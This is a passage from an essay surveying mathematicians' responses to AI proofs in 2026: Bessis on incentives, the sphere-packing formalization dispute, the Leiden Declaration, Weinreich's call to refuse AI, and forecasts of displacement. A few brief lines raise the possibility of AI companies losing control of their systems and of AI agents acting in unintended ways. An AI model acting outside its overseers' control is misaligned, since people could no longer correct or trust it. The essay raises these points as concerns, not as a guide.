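Bessis also suspects that existing concepts may already solve many open problems. He calls the unclaimed value in the existing literature the Overhang. It arises when one mathematician states a problem, another invents a concept for a different purpose, and nobody notices that the concept solves the problem. Bessis himself found that the invention he was proudest of was essentially equivalent to a construction in a distant branch of mathematics. A professional reads perhaps a few hundred papers in a career, while a language model can train on the whole literature. Bessis thinks most published research falls well within the Overhang. If he is right, AI threatens work on ordinary papers at least as much as work on famous conjectures, and most mathematicians depend on ordinary papers for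 their livelihoods.

Bessis's essay is subtitled "How AI could destroy mathematics and barely touch it". He is concerned with how the public sees mathematics. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had compared it to chess and Go, calling it a closed system with rules. If students, universities and governments believe that, a company whose system proves a famous conjecture appears to have won the game. Students leave and funding dries up, though the company has shown little interest in what the conjecture was for and people understand mathematics no better than before. In April, Bessis imagined a "nuclear scenario" in which an AI company spent billions of dollars on the Riemann hypothesis and produced a two-million-line Lean proof. Mathematicians would be correct in saying that nobody understood it, but they would sound like sore losers.

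He proposes that mathematicians make Thurston's case for understanding to the public before that happens. He also wants a scale of mathematical ability, like the levels used for self-driving cars, so that solving a set of problems would count as one step rather than the end of mathematics.

In *Beyond the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls that when he gave a talk at the École normale supérieure in Paris on 18 November, he expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis perhaps as early as 2027 or 2028. Alpöge announced an AI-assisted proof two days later. Bessis calls the fall of the theorem economy both "a first-order disaster and a near-miracle": a disaster for people whose careers depend on theorems, but also a chance to reward what he thinks mattered all along.

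### The sphere-packing episode and Avigad's call to adapt

The best concrete evidence for Bessis's argument about incentives comes from a dispute over a formal proof. Avigad (2026) describes it in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*. He was close to the events as director of the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, which the US National Science Foundation launched in 2025. In early 2024, the student Sidharth Hariharan and Maryna Viazovska began to formalize Viazovska's prizewinning proof of the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. Volunteers joined, as did a company called Math Inc., which contributed in November 2025 and then stopped communicating. A few months later, the project's leaders learned that the company had secretly used its AI agent to finish the formalization.

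Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, so Avigad considers the formalization "close to worthless" on its own. The volunteers wanted to understand the proof better and to build a library that later projects could use. AI-written code tends to be long and specific to its target, so somebody would have to rework it. The project's leaders feared that nobody would have a reason to do that work if Math Inc. declared the project done.

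Bessis and Avigad give different accounts of how the episode ended. Bessis describes 200,000 lines of orphaned code, with no credit left for anyone who cleaned it up. Avigad reports that Math Inc. agreed to credit the team properly and promised to help revise the code, and that the people involved were cautiously optimistic. Avigad knew the participants, so his account of the settlement deserves more weight. But the project needed a special agreement with the company because, as Bessis argues, the ordinary system of credit would not have rewarded the remaining work.

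Avigad is less concerned with prizes and priority than with who will employ mathematicians. Universities employ them partly because some students enjoy mathematics, and partly because engineers, economists and computer scientists have to take mathematics courses. AI could weaken both reasons. Avigad takes little comfort from the common reply that professional chess has survived chess engines, since no school makes children study chess from kindergarten onwards. He concludes that mathematicians should "own" AI, meaning that they should help deploy it and shape it to their purposes, and teach students to use it without losing their mathematical intuition. He would be happy to see AI help prove Goldbach's conjecture.

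Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a similar appeal in December in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026). He objects to the question "What will happen to mathematics?" because it turns mathematicians into spectators. He would rather they ask what they want to happen.

### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had already made one collective attempt at an answer. In September 2025 about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden. Over the next eight months a working group of 16, including Jarod Alper, Michael Barany and its convener, Jim Portegies, drafted the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which came out on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it the same day in *The IMU endorses the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence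 and Mathematics*, a circular letter from its secretary general (Sorger, 2026). More than 130 people had signed by then, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*, and the number later passed 2,600.

The declaration makes 23 recommendations: 11 to individual mathematicians, eight to mathematical organizations and non-profit funders, and four to policymakers. A few deal with authorship and attribution. Others range from staying informed about AI to funding public computing and regulating the industry.

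It asks authors to add a section to each paper listing the automated tools and computing resources they used, including language models and proof assistants. Referees should follow the publisher's rules, say how they used AI if the rules allow it, and take responsibility for any significant recommendation. Tao wants to avoid "at all costs" a situation where authors hide their use of AI because they fear their colleagues' disapproval. He reports using AI himself to search the literature, draw diagrams, complete text and turn his lecture slides into the essay.

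To ease referees' work, the declaration asks authors for precise and complete references to earlier results, and for formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate". Professional organizations might require a human description of the central argument whenever an automated tool has found it, or ask for an outside review before submission. Such a description would be close to a written version of Tao's expert talk. If authors complied, referees could spend less time looking for errors and missing citations and more time judging whether the result is interesting. They would still have to read the paper, and the declaration offers them no pay or credit for doing so.

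It also does not mention hiring people for exposition. It lists understanding among the values of mathematics and warns that AI may upset the incentive system, but none of its 23 recommendations is for departments to change what they reward. Tao calls it "an excellent starting point" and then goes further.

Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, finds the declaration's values well stated but argues that its recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than to preserve those values. The demand that results continue to appear in peer-reviewed venues is open to this criticism, since journals are one way to get people to check and absorb a proof, and perhaps not the best one. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, similarly worries that much of the writing on AI and mathematics, including some of his own, dwells too much on saving institutions such as peer review.

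### Whether anybody would want the work

Mathematicians may not want to explain a machine's proof. At the July panel, somebody asked who would volunteer to referee a hundred AI-generated proofs. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, did not expect many volunteers. He gets such proofs by email, he said, "And to be honest, I'm not going to check them. It's not fun." He also said that mathematicians have always valued human understanding and are only now having to examine the substitutes they used for it. A mathematician may care a great deal about understanding and still not want to spend a year explaining somebody else's theorem.

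Mathematicians also get more money and prestige for proving theorems than for explaining them. A mathematician who read Bessis's April essay objected that his own colleagues didn't seem to look down on exposition. Bessis agreed that many value it, but said that they still defer to theorem-proving when they hire, and that almost no large prizes or prestigious careers exist for anything else. A table by Collas comparing theorems with understanding lists grants, publication counts and teaching as what pays for theorems, and "Nothing, directly" as what pays for understanding.

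One answer is that explaining a machine's proof may be more creative than it sounds. The mathematician Emily Riehl, in Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete*, imagines that if AI found a proof people had difficulty understanding, they would try to prove the theorem themselves and might discover a new proof. This would be ordinary research, with the advantage of knowing that the theorem is true. It would suit the most interesting results but would help little with the hundreds of minor ones.

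Collas argues in more economic terms that once theorems take almost no effort to produce, the scarce part of the work becomes visible and may finally be valued. This may happen, but scarcity has not been enough so far. Referees are scarce too, yet most are still unpaid. Collas says the outcome depends on budgets, on what committees agree to count and on which jobs they offer young people. A young mathematician who turns to exposition before those decisions are made is taking a large risk.

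### How to judge an explanation

A hiring committee that wanted to reward explanation would need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. Credit for theorems rested on a rough but usable test, and explanation has no comparable one. Avigad writes in *Mathematical understanding* that philosophers have written considerably less about understanding in mathematics than in science. Bessis accepts that explanation is hard to judge, and he thinks mathematicians judged people by their theorems because they could not measure what they really cared about.

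Experts can judge exposition, as First Proof's reviewers did. Tao's expert talk is also a kind of test, similar to the thesis defences and job interviews mathematicians already use. But these methods take up experts' time, which is scarce, and they work best when the judges know the field. A committee judging across fields would be comparing impressions, and it would lose some of the protection against favouritism that Bessis credits to the old system.

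Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes a more mechanical method, which judges a paper's human contribution by subtracting everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Credit goes to what remains, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating a concept or organizing a theory. This at least gives committees a procedure, but the standard tools improve every few months. A paper that took three years could lose most of its merit between submission and review, and the credit for a candidate's past work would shrink with each new model.

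Litt thinks it "unwise" for the profession to reward whatever AI does badly, because models improve faster than universities adapt. AI systems arguably still lag behind people at building theories, asking questions and exposition. Borretti, in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, expects AI to become the better teacher as well, and sees no human audience for explanations of frontier mathematics. Borretti calls the hope that people will choose how to canonize AI's results "a nice cope".

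This is a serious objection to paying people for written explanations, which AI may soon produce better and more cheaply. It weakens Tao's position less, because he already assumes that AI exposition will improve. His test is whether a person understands the result well enough to explain it and answer questions, and a better machine-written paper does not by itself give anyone that understanding. Litt agrees that a machine could answer the most pressing questions and write beautifully about them without producing human understanding, and he expects the need for mathematicians to grow if people value that understanding. But this gives universities a reason to employ people who understand mathematics only if somebody will pay for that understanding when the answers are available without it.

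## The view that mathematicians should refuse AI

Weinreich, of Baruch College in New York, wants mathematicians to stop using AI altogether and to oppose its development in public, whereas Tao and Bessis want the profession to adapt to it. Weinreich's essay dates from the end of July 2026, when new AI results were appearing almost daily, and was revised in late September. Weinreich uses "natural mathematics" to mean mathematics that people do without AI.

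### Why an AI-written paper would be worth little

Weinreich starts from the premise that mathematicians value doing mathematics more than having the answers, much as an athlete's job is more to play the sport well than to win. Conferences invite people to speak about whatever they proved last, however minor. Graduate students have to write good papers but can mostly choose the topic. Mathematicians prize hard problems partly because they provoke so much research, and often avoid an "important" problem rather than compete over it.

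If that is right, it seems odd that departments judge people by their papers. Weinreich explains that a paper certifies that its author practised mathematics and came to understand a piece of it completely. The last premise is that people form such understanding by writing. Readers can test this by asking whether they best understand papers they have refereed, arguments they have sketched on a napkin, or work they have written up. If all this holds, an AI-written paper certifies nothing about anybody, nobody learned anything by writing it, and it has little mathematical value even if it correctly proves an important theorem.

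Weinreich thinks that if AI systems both write proofs and explain them, mathematicians will be in the position of a novice who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, taking White against one and Black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so the novice gets either a win and a loss or two draws, and a win would impress nobody. Weinreich cites Tao's blog post on the Jacobian counterexample as an example, because Tao disclosed that the explanation reported AI-generated thoughts. The comparison fits people who submit proofs they cannot vouch for. It fits Tao less well, since a novice who could explain the grandmasters' moves and answer questions about them would already understand a good deal of chess.

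The first premise is the easiest to attack. Zibrowius (2026), in *Disgusted by AI?*, calls the idea that mathematics used to be about common understanding and beauty a "feel-good fairy-tale". He argues that mathematicians have always most valued being first to prove something. Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, compares AI use to doping in *Slow Maths*, but she also admits that the profession had already made heroes of people for technical prowess and publications in prestigious journals. The premise therefore works better as an ideal than as a description of how mathematicians behave.

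Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, raise a problem for the second premise. They imagine two identical papers, one by an "AI vegan" (someone who avoids all AI) and one by a machine. People have always been able to publish mechanical calculations that they barely understood, and a person can study a machine's proof deeply. AI removes the presumption that an author has understood the paper. That is a good reason to treat the paper as weaker evidence about its author, but not to think less of the theorem.

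They are more sympathetic to the third premise, because people clarify definitions and discover things while writing. But Weinreich supports the claim that writing is "irreplaceable" only by appealing to readers' experience. Bessis, for one, understood his favourite theorem well enough to announce it without ever writing it up.

### Whether mathematicians have a choice

Weinreich accuses Tao and Jacob Tsimerman of determinism, the belief that mathematicians will have to use AI to stay current. Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July and announced within hours that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI, for its article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that he expects AI to become "robustly superhuman" very soon at what professional mathematicians now do. Weinreich replies that mathematicians govern their own profession and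 decide what it rewards, and that they could organize politically as other creative workers have.

The charge fits some writers better than others. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that "there is no button to opt out", although they also respect people who abstain. Tsimerman's forecast is about what machines will be able to do, so someone could accept it and still refuse to use them. The RH proof in November makes his forecast look more plausible, but it doesn't settle what a hiring committee should reward. Mathematicians control that decision, though they have very little control over what machines will be able to do.

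### Company power, funding and danger

Weinreich also has objections that do not depend on how people come to understand proofs, including one about money. If a university can generate papers at will, it is hard to see why it should pay professors to type prompts, or why politicians should fund them. But AI papers remain just as cheap when a department refuses to use AI. The department still has to persuade its funders that human understanding is worth paying for, so this objection works only if the argument about mathematics does.

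Another objection is that AI companies use mathematics as advertising. Mathematics suits this purpose because the public thinks it is extremely difficult, a machine can do it without a body, and theorems have no immediate commercial value, so companies can give them away. In the essay *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, the PhD student tasmin adds that the companies trained their models on mathematicians' papers and now threaten those mathematicians' jobs.

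The most serious objection is that the companies are trying to automate AI research and may lose control of the result, in which case mathematicians who helped them would share the blame. Weinreich takes OpenAI's ten mathematical results in August as a sign that this technology is already here, though ten proofs are weak evidence of that. The general worry doesn't depend on this example or on anything about mathematics, and someone who thought AI-written papers were excellent could still refuse to use AI because of the danger. But Tsimerman, who has co-written a paper on how AI could kill everyone, responded to a similar fear by going to work on safety inside a company.

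The argument about mathematics can also be made without the argument from danger, and would apply even to a harmless model that a university owned. But it is only an argument against letting AI find and write proofs, and gives no reason to avoid using AI for a literature search. The argument from danger covers every use of a company's model but not the harmless university one, so opposing all use of AI requires both arguments.

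### Weinreich's proposals

Weinreich wants every college mathematics department to have a committee on AI use, which anybody in the department could start. Departments would reserve some jobs for mathematicians who avoid AI, give AI-free papers more weight in tenure decisions, restrict students' use of AI and spend more on talks and seminars. National and international bodies would direct grants, prizes and conferences towards natural mathematics.

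The most original proposal is that journals replace authorship with co-ownership if AI use becomes mainstream anyway. Anyone who shows the understanding of a paper now expected from its author could claim to co-own it, even after publication. Weinreich leaves the procedure to the journals, but it might work as follows for a 40-page proof by an AI system.

1. The journal publishes the proof with no owner.
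2. A mathematician studies it until she can defend every step, and then applies to the journal.
3. The journal finds two sceptical examiners, and she explains the whole paper to them.
4. If they are satisfied, the journal lists her as a co-owner. Later applicants go through the same process, perhaps with her as an examiner.

Weinreich estimates that explaining an entire paper in full detail often takes a whole graduate course. If a course is 40 hours of lectures, the applicant and two examiners spend a total of 120 hours, not counting preparation. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said ordinary refereeing takes eight to ten hours per paper. Examining ten co-owners separately would take 1,200 hours. Finding just one owner for each of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October would take about 87,000 hours, or nearly 50 years of full-time work for one person.

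Journals could make this less time-consuming. Several applicants could teach one course together, or each could take a two-hour oral examination on the hardest steps, similar to Tao's expert talk. A short examination is easier to pass without full understanding, though, and examiners who already co-own a paper might favour their friends or keep rivals out. Weinreich accepts that the scheme would take "immense amounts" of time, but expects mathematicians to have more free time once they no longer write papers, and thinks the scheme sounds like fun. Students could attend the courses, so the time would not be wasted, but most AI-written papers would never get an owner.

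The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. If a mathematician can gain an author's understanding of an AI-written paper, then writing is not irreplaceable, and if nobody can, no AI-written paper will ever have a co-owner. Weinreich could reply that preparing a course is a kind of writing. That seems right, but it would mean that AI-written papers can lead to the understanding the essay says would be missing.

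### The Association for Human Mathematics

About 150 mathematicians emailed Weinreich in the six weeks after the essay first circulated, and this led to the Association for Human Mathematics, which more than 100 people launched on 9 September 2026. Three days later, the association announced that its main goal was to protect mathematics and mathematicians "from the jaws of AI companies" (Association for Human Mathematics, 2026). It set up working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policies.

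Membership of the Association for Human Mathematics is free, public and open to people in mathematical research from graduate level upwards. According to the association's *Members* page, everyone who joins commits not to give commercial AI companies technical labour, mathematical knowledge, advice or publicity, and not to publish AI-generated mathematical texts, including referee reports and lecture notes. Members can also join the "AI-free caucus" by committing not to use AI models in their research at all.

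The association had about 700 members in late September, and its own page later listed 808, including 532 in the caucus. *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026), from the small French news site Actu Alt Plus, gives the latest count of 1,008 members on 21 October, including 654 in the caucus.

About a third of the members have not promised to give up AI in their research. The binding commitments allow a member to use a model to find a proof and then write the paper themselves. These commitments are much milder than total opposition, though they match Weinreich's claim that understanding comes from writing.

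On 7 October, the day after OpenAI's big release, the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Its *Statements* (2026) page calls the release "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship, and notes that an independent advisory group of mathematicians had asked companies not to test advanced problems on their internal models.

Criticism of the companies is far more popular than abstention. On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration that the companies' goals were severely misaligned with those of mathematicians, and about 8,000 people had endorsed it by late September. Signing a declaration is much easier than changing how one works, so it does not show the same degree of conviction as abstaining.

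### Whether abstainers could prove it and compete

If jobs were reserved for mathematicians who don't use AI, applicants would have a reason to lie about using it, and a committee could not easily catch them. When the AI system Danus reproduced Ronnie Cheng's unpublished result, its proof was equivalent to Cheng's, so reading a proof may not show whether AI produced it. Vague disclosures do not help much. In late September a journal asked one of the two authors, Hadari and Koberda, for a quick opinion on a paper by a prominent mathematician. He came to suspect that AI had generated all of it, but the paper's disclosure of AI help was not detailed enough for him to tell.

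It is also unclear what counts as refusing AI, since a mathematician who abstains may still build on other people's AI-assisted papers. Departments could test candidates' understanding of their work in person, but that would not show whether they had abstained.

Mathematicians who refuse AI would also work more slowly. *As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying* (Allison, 2026) describes a lecturer in Johannesburg who gave Claude a problem that had stumped him. Claude solved it within 30 minutes, which left him relieved but also disconcerted.

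The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, whom Allison quotes, thinks people will probably struggle to keep up with AI at problem-solving even if the models stop improving. The PhD student tasmin concedes that people can lie about using AI and that those who abstain will lose out to those who use it. Mathematicians who share unfinished ideas also risk somebody with a good model finishing the work first.

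Work on fluid equations shows that mathematicians who abstain from AI can still contribute but risk going unrecognised. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa spent several years studying equations simpler than Navier–Stokes and constructing solutions that break down. Córdoba says they use pencil and paper, not AI. According to Gamburd, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge then took the same programme much further with machine assistance, and OpenAI's agents also built on human work when they settled the Navier–Stokes problem. The pencil-and-paper work was valuable, but a committee that counted only the final theorem would have missed it. Abstainers therefore need the change in incentives that Tao and Bessis want, perhaps more than anyone else does.

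### What refusal would cost

Some people simply want to know the answers. András Juhász argues in Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians should preserve the human ability to explore mathematics, but should not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. For example, number theorists have proved many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof of the hypothesis would turn all of them into theorems, even if nobody understood it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that such a proof would have little mathematical value.

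The objection tasmin finds strongest is that refusal would hold back knowledge. In the essay, tasmin concedes this but argues that the public benefits from mathematicians mainly through teaching and training, and that the ethical case against the companies outweighs the lost theorems. The first claim is plausible for most pure mathematics. The second depends on how much one mathematician's refusal restrains an AI company, which is probably very little unless many others join in. Companies can also keep proving theorems without the mathematicians who refuse, as OpenAI did in October.

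### Whether AI help can coexist with understanding

Many mathematicians say they use AI and still understand their work. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes asking two or three other models to find what is wrong with a promising AI argument, then reading it critically himself. He sees no good reason to let a machine prove Lemma 3.2 but not Theorem A. Buckmaster's telephone call with Tao is another example. Gamburd, who is no admirer of AI companies, cares whether people still understand why a theorem is true, not how much of the work a machine did.

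Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind goes further in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), a reply to the Fields medallists. He argues that what counts as understanding has always changed, and that understanding an AI proof may take a community of mathematicians, since no individual could fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups either. That is fair, but it requires a community of mathematicians who want to do this work.

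Using AI could also deprive mathematicians of the experience of discovery, which they might miss even if they understand an AI proof perfectly. Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral fellow in India who has used substantial AI help in a few papers, reports in Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026) that the experience feels different from discovering something himself.

These cases show that AI help does not always destroy understanding. They are weaker evidence about the long run, because Idrissi and Buckmaster learned to prove theorems before AI could do it for them. In tasmin's comparison, mathematics is a living language that people learn in order to speak. If machines did all the speaking, mathematicians could go on reading it, as people now read Latin, but "people don't learn dead languages very well". *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students,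 says that machines can no more take over all of mathematics than all of dancing, but that it could still become virtually impossible for a person to reach professional expertise.

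## The view that people will no longer be needed to prove theorems

Mathematicians who refuse AI cannot stop other people from using it, and some of their colleagues expect machines to take over theorem-proving whatever the profession decides. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* on 15 September, a week after OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, that he never again expects to be "actually needed to prove" a theorem. Any he does prove will be for enjoyment or instruction.

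Aaronson describes this view as what a sceptic from 2006 would hold today after honestly updating their position. Twenty years ago, he recalls, even cautious computer scientists said the time to panic would come when AI solved major mathematical problems, such as those with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. He has no patience with people who now name some further feat that AI would have to manage first. His complaint that they are inconsistent is fair, but it doesn't show that AI will manage the further feat.

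### Tsimerman, Ono and their employers

In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), published as he received his Fields Medal in July, Jacob Tsimerman predicted that AI would be better than mathematicians "at doing math within two years". He has stopped taking graduate students because he worries that a conventional research project would prepare them for a career that may not exist. He loves being the first to solve hard problems, and he thinks many people who share this taste might give up mathematics if machines made that impossible.

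In May he had written on X that his main research area would disappear if anyone proved the general form of the Zilber–Pink conjecture, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026) reports in *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI*. The general form extends the conjecture he won his medal for helping to prove. Professors, postdocs and students all work on special cases of it, and they would all have to find new problems at once. A field could recover from that when it happened once in a generation, but OpenAI's October release dealt with 372 problems in a day.

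Ken Ono left academia for the start-up Axiom Math. On 10 September he told about 150 students, postdocs and professors at Berkeley that the profession the students were preparing for "might not even exist" when they graduated, or might be very different from what they expected. The audience was angry, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). Ono had changed his mind after Epoch AI recruited him to write problems that ChatGPT would get wrong and he struggled to find any. "If our goal is always to stay ahead of AI, we're going to lose," he says in YesPress' *The Professor Who Lost His Race With the Machine*.

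Ono and Tsimerman both now work for companies that benefit when people believe such forecasts. Howlett (2026) reports in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that the AI industry sees mathematics as a way to persuade investors that it is on the path to superintelligence. Tsimerman's case is less simple, because he joined OpenAI to work on safety and had published his worries before he announced the move. The notes to TOE's (2026) podcast interview with him describe him as leaving academia temporarily and grieving as he does so. Readers don't have to rely on either man's word, because the theorems are public.

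### The argument for displacement

None of them sets the argument out formally, but it rests on roughly these premises:

1. AI is getting better at proving theorems, quickly, and will go on getting better.
2. An AI proof costs less than the same proof by a person, or soon will.
3. Nobody knows of any step in finding a proof that only people can do.

If all of them are true, anyone who wants a theorem proved will soon have no practical reason to ask a person.

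The best evidence for the first premise is how often well-informed people have underestimated the speed of AI's progress. In January 2026 Daniel Litt, quoted by the blogger Alberto (2026), put the models at about the level of a contest problem. In February *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, likened AI to an early graduate student and predicted that change would come "slower rather than faster". At the start of August, Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success, and about five weeks later it made its Navier–Stokes announcement. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at a dinner on 19 November whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years off. He advised against being sure of such things, and woke up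 the next morning to the news that Levent Alpöge had obtained one. The proof covers the generalized hypothesis, which makes the same statement about a large family of related functions, and runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean.

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture by Leslie Valiant, known as VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. The determinant and the permanent of an n-by-n table of numbers add up the same products of entries, except that the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. There are fast methods for computing the determinant, and Valiant conjectured that there are none for the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that Anthropic's proof shows the permanent takes at least about exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications to compute, for some constant c, while OpenAI's has 5/4 in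 place of 4/3. Any fixed power n^k equals exp(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n however large k is, so no method can finish in a number of steps bounded by a power of n. The best known method takes about 2^n steps, vastly more than either bound, so a great deal remains to be proved about the permanent, though people may not be needed to prove it.

Two companies reached this point on the same day, which suggests that the ability isn't unique to one exceptional model. Progress could still stall, but anyone who predicts that now needs a reason, because the general expectation of a slowdown has held up poorly all year.

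The premise that AI is cheaper than mathematicians is true for most results but doubtful for the hardest. Estimates for OpenAI's October results ranged from $100 to $1,000 each. Aaronson puts the computing for Navier–Stokes at $15 million or more, for a solution that covers only fluids pushed by a smooth external force. The case without such a force was still open when he wrote. The same money would employ a mathematician for a century at $150,000 a year. But mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades, and the agents took 88 hours. A company that wants the answer badly enough will pay, so AI may replace people in settling famous problems well before it becomes cheaper than they are.

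The last premise only describes what anybody has found so far. OpenAI's model failed on about nine-tenths of the problems it tried in October, but this is weak evidence that people will still be needed, because people had not solved those problems either. A better test is whether people can still prove things that the best models cannot. The Computational Complexity post describes a hypothetical AI so good that, if it fails to resolve a conjecture, "you might as well not try". Nobody has shown that AI has reached that level. For example, every system that tried Larry Guth's First Proof problem failed to solve it.

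### Proving theorems, doing mathematics and getting paid

The predictions that AI will prove the theorems, that mathematics will have no use for people, and that nobody will pay mathematicians are separate. People often slide from one to the next, but few make all three.

Aaronson commits himself only to the claim that people will no longer be needed to prove theorems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he wants to keep human understanding central, partly because people who grasped the ideas behind OpenAI's results could use them in many new ways. He adds that this reason disappears for anyone happy to leave the understanding to AI as well. Litt's view has changed a lot since January. He now assumes that AI will soon be robustly superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics, but still argues that human understanding can deepen. Tsimerman thinks AI may surpass people at every mathematical task,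 including asking good questions and explaining the answers. He also wants mathematicians to study how groups of AI agents behave and to prove that they won't act in unintended ways. If his two-year forecast is right, it is hard to see how people would keep doing that work for long, unless they insist on it because they don't trust AI systems to certify one another.

Borretti goes furthest. He expects AI to develop better taste than people, so that a person who chooses its research directions will get worse results than one who just gives it a proof checker and pays its running costs. People could study what it finds, but only until getting from elementary mathematics to the frontier takes more than a lifetime. He expects science and engineering to stop needing human readers too, because firms that wait for their staff to understand a result will lose to firms that don't. He rejects the comfort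 people take from chess because a better mathematician is useful to all of science, which makes the pressure to replace people much stronger than in chess, where a better engine is no use to anyone outside the game. Borretti admits that he writes with more certainty than he has, and he doesn't think any of this is inevitable, since people could choose not to build such systems.

*Math after AI*, an August essay on the blog Windows on Theory, accepts much of what Borretti says about AI's abilities but rejects the conclusion. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who also does safety research at OpenAI, writes most of the blog. The essay warns that anyone who hopes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems, writing exposition or building theories will be disappointed. It still argues that people have a place in mathematics, for reasons that have little to do with who is best at proving theorems.

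One argument for keeping mathematicians is that they have always taught, and people will need to know more if they want to stay in control of their future as AI grows more powerful. This seems right, but it is a better argument for employing teachers than researchers, and Borretti expects AI to be better at teaching too.

Another argument for keeping people is their curiosity. In 1940 G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity. Number theory now underlies public-key cryptography, and GPS depends on relativity. Such uses can take decades to appear, so it would take a long time to learn whether a research community of AI systems was choosing its questions as well as people do. Removing people would therefore be risky. This is the essay's most persuasive argument, but it supports keeping people only until AI has a track record of its own.

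*Math after AI* also responds to the worry that people will be unable to follow. Undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, which took some of the most brilliant people in history to work out, because later generations found abstractions that made it manageable. The essay expects AI to compress its own findings in a similar way, though readers might not follow every step, just as nobody now checks a computer's multiplication by hand. Whether this overcomes Borretti's receding frontier depends on whether the compression keeps pace with the discoveries, and a few months of results are too little evidence to tell.

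Ono and Tsimerman come closest to predicting that mathematicians' paid jobs will vanish, though both hedge. The danger to these jobs may not depend on what AI can do. Two people at the July congress pointed Understanding AI to a White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. A government convinced by this argument could cut mathematics departments while people were still better than machines at much of the work.

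*Math after AI* presents money as a fairly minor concern, because scholars have found it in many ways. Archimedes advised a king, Fermat practised law, and states began paying for pure research only from the seventeenth century. This history shows that mathematics can survive without its present funding, but it is less reassuring for people who hoped to make a living from mathematics, since Fermat relied on another profession for his income.

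Po-Shen Loh of Carnegie Mellon University rejects this view. In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (2026), he predicts that controlling AI will create more skilled jobs than there are people to fill them. He observes that no species has ever handed control to a less capable one, and concludes that people must stay in control in every field. But these would be jobs controlling AI, and many people with mathematical training might hold them without anyone being paid to do pure mathematics.

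### Whether AI has new ideas

The most common argument against the view that AI will replace mathematicians is that it only rearranges what people have already thought of. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist at EPFL in Lausanne and Imperial College London, gave the best-known version in an interview that the *New York Times* published on 7 February 2026, according to EPFL's *Professor Martin Hairer on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematical Research* (2026). A student had asked him whether mathematics would lose some of its magic if machines became much better at solving problems, and Hairer replied that mathematics was "quite 'safe'". The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had seen no plausible example of a language model "coming up with a genuinely new idea and/or concept". The Computational Complexity post agreed five days later,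 but warned that this could change quickly, since a few months earlier its author would have said that AI had yet to prove a new theorem.

By August the objection had become more specific. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorts the year's results into counterexamples, such as the one to the Jacobian conjecture, and new uses of known techniques. The unit-distance result shows how the two can combine. Most mathematicians expected Erdős's conjecture to be true, so they tried to prove it. The counterexample uses algebraic number theory, and the essay suggests that an expert in that subject would probably have found one by looking, but had no reason to look. The essay grants that finding such a connection is creative, but AI had not developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. OpenAI's Brown said that month that its model Astra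 was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures, which carries some weight because it ran against his employer's interest. The essay guesses that AI will acquire this kind of creativity "sooner rather than later".

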